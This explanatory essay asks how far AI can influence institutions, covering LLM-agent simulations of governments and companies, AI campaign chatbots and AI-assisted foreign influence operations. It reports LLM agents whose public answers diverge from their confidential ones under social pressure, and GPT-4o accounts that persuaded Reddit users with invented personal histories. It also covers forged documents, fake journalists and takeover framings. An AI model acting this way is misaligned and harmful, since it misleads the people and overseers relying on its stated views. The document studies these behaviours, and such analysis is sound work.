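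They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exponential time is enough for a single agent with incomplete information.

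The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of agents and steps. If an agent chooses between two actions at each of five steps and sees one of two signals between steps, it can face 31 different histories of signals, so it has 2^31, or about two billion, possible plans. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of plans. With ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a teamwork problem. Two agents each privately learn one position on a huge grid and name a tile for it, and they lose a point if the tiles break the puzzle's rules. Since any two positions might come up, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid.

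The theorem shows that some cases are very hard, but a town council's problem may not be one of them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies much easier classes of the problem, including some that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The problem is easier when one agent's actions don't affect what happens to another, as when one official checks the cost of the library while a colleague checks the site.

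The resident needs only a good plan, not the best one, but accepting a good plan does not always avoid the difficulty shown by the theorem. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that approximating the best plan is also very hard in the worst case. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) offers a method that gets as close to the best plan as desired with finite time and memory, even when the task has no fixed end, but the time and memory needed can still be enormous.

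The theorem also leaves out the resident's main problem, which is persuading people. Its agents already share a goal and will follow whatever plan they receive. Even if finding a perfect plan for a council were infeasible, the council could still be easy to influence, for instance if everyone copies the mayor.

### Institutions made of language models

Researchers have simulated institutions with language models as the members. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used public records such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings to create agents representing governments, companies and other groups affected by AI policies. In one set of debates, each agent could choose another agent to convince or ally with, send it an argument, and revise its own position.

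Across 4,254 such pitches, 77% went to agents that already shared the sender's position. The rate was 70% for agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and 84% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of this could be chance. If 80% of the agents in a debate held one position and 20% the other, choosing at random would produce a match 68% of the time. Talking to allies isn't always a mistake, since a persuasion cascade can start with one, but the cascade has to reach someone who disagrees. These pitches rarely changed anyone's position. In a ten-agent debate about the 2022 US controls on chip exports, none of the 270 pitches changed anyone's position.

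That may be realistic, since a government rarely abandons its interests because of a well-written message. The set-up may also explain it, because the agents in the chip debates received objectives and limits they were not supposed to give up. In a related experiment, the agents could also propose joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined a US actor with a Chinese one. When the researchers required them to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did join the two sides. The models could propose deals with opponents but didn't do so by default, so a campaigner who used one might have to tell it to look beyond the library's existing supporters.

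Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, compared a simulated negotiation with a real one. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to argue for three Belgian parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019, and gave each access to its party's manifesto. A fourth agent, based on the largest party's model, acted as broker and drafted an agreement over four rounds. The researchers repeated this three times for 22 policy areas and had another model compare the 2,629 resulting provisions with the real agreement.

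| Origin of the provision | In the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken intact from a manifesto | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Weakened version of a manifesto promise | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Compromise between manifestos | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Invented during the debate | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All provisions | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

The last row also includes a small group of provisions that the agents invented before the debate began. The agents often found the right subject but made up a budget, deadline or institution for it. They did best on education, where 23.2% of provisions were in the real agreement, and almost worst on finance, at 1.1%.

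These figures would mean more alongside a random baseline. The real negotiators also started from their manifestos, so clauses picked at random from those documents would sometimes match the real agreement. Only a higher score than that would show that the simulated bargaining added anything. Gemma 3 also came out years after the agreement, so the agreement may have been in its pretraining data. No human expert checked the labels. The compromises are the most encouraging result, because they matched the real agreement at least as well as promises copied from a manifesto.

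*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep an organisation running through a simulated year. Fifteen agents played the boss, managers and workers of a software company. The paper's system, TaskWeave, broke yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly tasks, passed these down the hierarchy, and stored the results for later tasks to use. Another model turned each plan into a checklist and judged from summaries of the work which items the agents had completed.

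With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents completed 82% of monthly items on time and 93% eventually. With the weaker GLM-4-Flash, they completed 58% of weekly items on time and 68% eventually, and their monthly plans were too disorganised to score. All six models in the study are old, so current ones would probably do better. But tasks in this company were mostly requests for documents, and everyone worked towards the same goals. In a real company, a department head might agree to a plan and then quietly withhold the staff it needs for months.

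*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) looked for behavior closer to office politics. Two copies of the same model discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At every turn, each agent gave a public answer and a confidential one that its partner would never see. The study tested ten models on five versions of each of the three scenarios and repeated each test five times, for a total of 750 runs.

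In the basic version, the agent under study took different sides in public and in confidence 2.8% of the time. When the scenario included a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as a past favour or a coming decision about funding, the rate rose to 39.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two answers differed in over 90% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9.3%. In the promotion scenario, one agent said in confidence that it had gone along with the committee out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient.

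The agents had unequal roles in the basic version too, so rank alone had little effect. They changed what they said in public when the prompt attached negative consequences to dissent. The confidential answers may not be what the models "really" think, since they are answers to a different audience. Even so, counting such agents' public votes would be a misleading way to tell whether an argument had worked.

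### Simulating an institution, working in one and changing one

A model could be good at predicting what a council will do, working with its staff, or changing how it votes. These abilities are easy to confuse because all three produce transcripts of agents discussing policy.

| Study | What it measured | Ability it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Match with recorded outcomes, and who approached whom | Simulating |
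| Van Mulders and colleagues | Match with a real coalition agreement | Simulating |
| Zhu, Yue and colleagues | Tasks completed by agents with shared goals | Cooperating |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Public answers compared with confidential ones | Behaviour under social pressure, which affects both |

None of these studies measured whether a model could change a real institution's decision. A good simulation might help a model do that, but nobody faces real consequences when a simulated council agrees or refuses.

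Each ability needs its own test. For simulation, the best test is a forecast that researchers record before the outcome and compare with a simple rule. When Le and colleagues predicted whether policies would be adopted, guessing from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86, which was better than a model given only the bill (0.80) but worse than one also given the preceding events (0.89). They have stored 68 predictions about pending measures to check after the US Congress adjourns in January 2027, so that no model could have already read the results.

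To test cooperation, researchers should give agents private information and tasks that require one another's help, as in the simulated house where leading models often failed to finish joint tasks. They should also give some agents conflicting goals. They could then count completed tasks, broken promises and work that agents accepted but never did.

Testing influence over real decisions is much harder because the sample size is the number of institutions, not the number of people. Talking to all seven members of a council still yields only one decision. Suppose 20% of councils would fund a library anyway and a model's help would raise that to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 290 councils in each group.

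A cheaper experiment could use groups of seven volunteers. Each group would have real money to give to a local cause if at least four members agreed. In some groups, the model could speak to members only in private. In others, it could also call a meeting. Before and after the model spoke to them, researchers would ask each member in confidence what they wanted and what they expected the others to do. If private support rose but the group still didn't act, the model would have persuaded people without coordinating them. If groups that met did act, common knowledge would be a likely explanation, although members might also have persuaded one another.

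### What published descriptions leave out

In all her calculations, the resident assumes that she knows whose approval she needs. The council's website lists four officials, and she has a 90% chance with each, so she expects to succeed 66% of the time. The website doesn't mention the deputy clerk, who has no formal say but has worked there for twenty years, and whom the finance director always consults. If there is only a 20% chance that the deputy clerk would support the plan, her real chance of success is 13%.

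Past favours are just as hard to find in print. A councillor may vote for anything a colleague proposes because that colleague once saved the swimming pool in her ward. Someone who read only the minutes might conclude from their votes that the two share a philosophy. Some procedures are also unwritten. The published deadline for budget requests may be in November, while everyone inside knows that the finance team stops costing new projects after its September meeting.

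Le and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their simulation. They reconstructed their agents from public records, which capture lobbying, lawsuits and public statements better than private negotiation, so the agents reflect what an outside analyst could have observed. Such an analyst could learn a great deal about a chip company but might find nothing about a deputy clerk except a name in a staff directory.

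Records of what an institution has done seem more useful for predicting its decisions than descriptions of what it is like. In *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,052 real decisions by 44 organisations and asked a small model to predict the later ones. A prediction scored 100 if it matched the decision, 0 if it contradicted it and 50 if it did neither. On the 35 organisations with long histories, the model averaged 61.5 with no background, 62.0 with a written profile of the organisation and 68.7 with rules derived from the organisation's earlier decisions. Le and colleagues likewise found that detailed profiles of an agent's interests helped some models and hurt another, while examples of past behaviour helped more reliably.

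People can infer an unwritten rule from past decisions. If the council has never funded a project that reached the finance team in October, a careful reader of ten years of budgets could work out the September cutoff. But many unwritten rules leave no such trace, because people who know them don't submit requests that would fail. The rules also change. Zou and colleagues predicted later decisions better when they revised their rules as new decisions came in, with an average score of 72.1 compared with 68.6 when they left the rules unchanged.

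An assistant with access to the council's internal email would have much more information than one that had read only its website, though perhaps not what staff say to each other in person. Many councils have someone like the deputy clerk, so a model without that access can still advise the resident to find out who it is. She has to ask someone who works there for the name, and she will have to ask again when the deputy clerk retires.

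## Dividing a demanding strategy among people, scripts and software

The resident could learn the deputy clerk's name from a friend at the town hall and then have a language model write the letter. Winning over the council would still take inside knowledge, good timing and clear writing, but the model would only have to do the writing. A strategy can therefore require far more than any model used in it can do.

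In some political campaigns in the United States, software already holds conversations with voters, while people decide what it can discuss and what to do afterwards. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. One vendor, Convos.ai, loads its software with a campaign's speeches, press releases and website, and limits it to discussing that material. The software also scores each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone eager to work for the campaign. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, telephoned voters whom his campaign's chatbot had ranked as strongly opposed to him.

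The split can also go the other way. A model could decide what the resident should say to the budget official, and she could say it to him in person, using the trust she has built up.

### Persuasion tools and the people who use them

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that AI could change the world by making people easier to influence, even if no AI had goals of its own. The tools Kokotajlo imagined ranged from software that tests and targets propaganda to drugs that make people more suggestible. One was a coach that reads the conversation so far and everything known about the target, then suggests what the user should say next. Only the user talks to the target. He thought a chatbot not smart enough to be a good conversation partner might still be a good coach.

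A coach wouldn't have to be brilliant to be useful. Kokotajlo thought that making requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal, and the gain compounds when several people must agree. If five officials must each approve the library and a coach raises each one's chance of agreeing from 60% to 78%, the chance that all five agree rises from 8% to 29%.

He expected ideological movements to use such tools on outsiders and on their own members, to protect them from rival ideas. The movements with the most money and data would have the best tools, so a few powerful ideologies might crowd out the rest, and society would become worse at noticing and solving its problems. He called all this speculation. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences against them to improve too, and put only a 5% chance on the subject being more important than AI alignment, the problem of getting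 AI systems to do what people want.

In the post's subtitle, Kokotajlo asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In a later comment, he called that phrase a mistake and said he couldn't remember why he had written it. He guessed that he had been thinking of the point after which it is too late to reduce the risk from AI, and that point might come without a takeover. He also suggested that an ideology taking over the world with the help of AI tools could count as an AI takeover, though a weird one.

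The phrase was misleading because people supply plenty of agency in his scenario. In one version, people use a persuasion tool on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs, and their movement grows until it conquers everyone else. They rely on the AI for persuasion but do the planning themselves. Withdrawing the phrase doesn't weaken the argument that such tools could matter, but it clarifies that the argument depends on what their users can do.

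### What can replace a missing ability

A script reduces the skill needed during a conversation, but somebody has to foresee the objections and write the answers. Similarly, Convos's approved material keeps the software from inventing policies for the candidate, but the software can't help a voter whose question the campaign didn't foresee.

Trying many messages and keeping whatever works takes less judgment, since nobody has to know in advance which message is best. But it requires many recipients, often a surprising number. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Suppose a different opening would raise that to 2.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the campaign would have to send each version to about 12,000 people. Comparing two openings would therefore take about 24,000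 texts, slightly more than the campaign sent in total.

Choosing the message that gets the most replies can also mean choosing one that was only lucky. If 20 equally good messages each go to 1,000 people, and each recipient has a 2% chance of replying, the average message gets 20 replies, but the luckiest gets about 29. The campaign's organizers might then think that message was nearly 50% better than the others.

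Trying many recipients has a different limit, because it helps only when more than one of them could grant the request. A charity that wants to open a library in any town could write to 70 councils, and if each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing, it would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The resident wants a library in her own town, so she has only one council to ask. A clumsy message could also hurt her later requests, since she will have to face the same finance director next year, while a fraudster can move on to another victim.

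Stored notes make a long-running strategy less dependent on memory, but they don't show which entry made a difference, and somebody has to keep them up to date. They also reduce privacy. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm Vector Political, told CBS News about a woman who texted with one of the firm's chatbots for 30 to 45 minutes and then described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about. Campaigns can receive full transcripts of such conversations. In a small town, an official who found out that the resident kept a file on him might stop confiding in her.

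A model that reasons before each reply is less likely to choose the wrong action despite having the right facts, a mistake that some of the fast systems in customer service made. Reasoning takes time and computing power. People hardly notice a delay in a text conversation, and Vector's chatbots already pause while a second bot checks their answers, but a long silence on a doorstep would be awkward. Reasoning also can't reveal an objection that the councillor has kept to himself.

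A campaign that runs many copies of one agent doesn't have to recruit, train and organise volunteers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated with one another, but this is not evidence that they could influence a human institution. The library still needs four of the council's seven votes, no matter how many copies contact the council.

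Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a persuader gets the town's borrowing figures wrong. If seven volunteers prepared independently and each visited one councillor, the chance that all seven would make the error, so that no councillor heard the right figures, would be one in ten million. With seven copies of one agent working from the same material, it could be close to 10%.

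Software can't always replace human contact, either. In *relational organising*, supporters recruit their own friends. *AI and Voter Engagement* argues that an assistant could draw on years of correspondence to write a personal message to each of a hundred friends, but that the messages won't change anyone's vote if they influence only the friends' own assistants.

### Is an institutional strategy just a series of messages?

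Even with all these substitutes available, a model may need more than the ability to write well to carry out a whole strategy. Each of the resident's steps is a message that a model might be able to write: one to the schools director, then one to the finance director, then remarks at a meeting.

Even when a social strategy consists entirely of messages, someone has to decide which messages to send and in what order. Perfect letters to the four officials listed on the council's website would still leave out the deputy clerk. And the same report was more likely to win over both directors if the schools director read it first.

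Someone also has to notice when a message fails. Suppose the plan works only if five messages in a row succeed, and each has an 80% chance. If the resident notices a failure, she can retry that message once with the same chance of success. Otherwise, she carries on and the plan fails.

| Chance of noticing each failure | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 82% |

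The writing is equally good in every row. If she does the noticing, a model that only writes can be part of a plan that works 82% of the time. A model with access to replies, calendars and voting records might also be able to choose, order and check the messages, but good letters would not be evidence that it could.

### AI persuasion in elections

In experiments, AI systems have out-argued champion debaters and raised more money than professional canvassers. If that skill carries over beyond experiments, some of its effects should be visible in elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such effects in the 2026 midterms and on social media and found no evidence of them.

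His most expensive example is advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed four left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such ads may have failed because they were often absurd. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, found none of them memorable but thought they were useful for reinforcing themes.

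These ads are weak evidence about the skill measured in experiments, because they are static messages that viewers can't argue with. AI made the pictures cheaper, but a person presumably thought of the Trojan horse. The sample is also skewed. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says its researchers looked for AI disclaimers, news reports about AI ads, and visible signs of AI. These checks could easily miss an ad with real actors and a script by a language model, so the estimate mostly covers ads that people could recognise as AI. One Texas programmer told NHPR that seeing such an ad made him think its makers didn't care about their work.

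Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if AI messaging had produced a late swing toward Republicans, they should have beaten their polls. The polling error makes a large late swing less likely, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls miss for many other reasons. It also can't rule out an earlier swing, which would already have been in the polls.

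Text conversations resemble the experiments more closely. Tadepalli notes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign texted responded, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The first figure comes from Parsi. The second comes from Santalucia, whose firm sells the service, and he was describing voters who reply to chatbots in general. An hour of texting may contain only a few messages. Vector says it sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one conversation for every 86 texts.

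Low reach alone could explain why nobody noticed an effect. CBS News cites an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. If Parsi's chatbot had been as persuasive, it would have moved the average person his campaign texted by 0.017 × 4, or about 0.07 points.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that persuading someone is the easy part, getting their attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That could decide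 a close race, but the gain is modest given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free. Most of the remaining money presumably goes to getting people's attention.

AI has done well outside the laboratory where people have already offered their attention. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts that used GPT-4o, and the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. The model had reached only about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which paid contractors rated its written arguments against ones from the forum.

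The accounts had an unfair advantage because they used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch argues that this makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is reasonable, but the forum is still unrealistic because its members had asked strangers to argue with them, which few voters do.

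### What people did in influence operations

People who run foreign influence operations have fewer scruples than political campaigners and are often more patient. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on such operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of impact. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two that went much further, one Russian and one Iranian, both of which had used ChatGPT.

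The Russian operation scored 5, the highest score OpenAI had given. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Its operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, to interview experts and write reports.

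The model played a smaller part, since much of the centre's published material seemed to be the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but mostly to write internal reports, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The operation's high score is therefore better evidence of what an organisation with local staff can do than of what a model can do. A politician's comment shows only that the operation's material reached the politician, not that it changed a vote or a policy.

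In the Iranian operation, the model did more of the writing. It polished articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, and drafted emails pitching them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. This operation scored 4. It also used AI to produce batches of social media comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI found little sign of engagement with them.

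The operators could use the same model to write articles and comments, but only the articles had much reach. An established outlet already has readers, whereas an unknown account posting comments has to attract them. By persuading one editor, the operators could reach thousands of people, and choosing that route may have mattered more than the quality of the prose. However, publication doesn't show that the articles changed readers' minds.

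A false front does not by itself attract an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its website was full of copied academic work and had an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, but the campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

People in these operations sometimes missed failures or had reasons to overlook them. OpenAI found internal reports that used misleading calculations to exaggerate success. The Russian operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. A model that helps write such reports makes it harder for the organisation to tell which messages work, and if the operators' bosses believed the reports, they might keep paying for comments that nobody read.

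OpenAI's reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught using its models. An operation that hid better, or ran an open model on its own computers, would not appear in them. The reports show how some operations divided the work, but not how common successful operations are.

### Why so little of the effect is visible

Limited reach has the most direct support. It can explain the tiny average effect of campaign texts even if every conversation worked as well as in an experiment, and it fits both the success on Reddit and the contrast between the Iranian articles and comments. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also lists the difficulty of reaching audiences as one reason generative AI affected recent elections less than many people had feared. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their beliefs very strongly and tend to trust the AI by default.

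Campaigns have also barely begun to hold AI conversations with voters. Katie Harbath, a consultant on politics and technology, told CBS News that they still seemed to be experimenting. Vector's 35,000 conversations are a lot for one firm, but their effect would hardly be noticeable in a national election. This explanation will weaken if campaigns use the tools widely in 2028 and still see no effect.

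Some effects may be real but too small to detect. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 3 million people in each of two groups to detect an average shift of 0.07 points. Also, no one counts the ordinary speeches and emails that staff write with a model's help.

It is harder to tell whether AI lacks some ability that persuasion outside experiments requires. Linch puts current systems between the median person and the median professional, mainly because their visible effects are so small. But he defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what a group knows in common. Low reach is then partly a sign of missing ability, whereas under a narrower definition a system could be an excellent persuader even if nobody answered it.

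The 1.7% response rate doesn't settle this either, because there is no matching figure for texts from Parsi's volunteers. If people ignored those texts just as often, the low rate would be due to texting rather than the software.

A campaign could test getting attention and changing minds separately by randomising twice. Volunteers would write half of the opening texts and a model the other half, to see whose texts get more replies. The campaign would then randomly assign everyone who replied to either a persuasive chatbot or one that only answered questions about how to vote, and measure their opinions in a later survey. With the same standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 4-point effect would take about 880 completed surveys in each group. If 1.7% of people replied and a quarter of those answered the survey, the campaign would have to send about 414,000 texts, less than a seventh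 of the number Vector sent in one election season.
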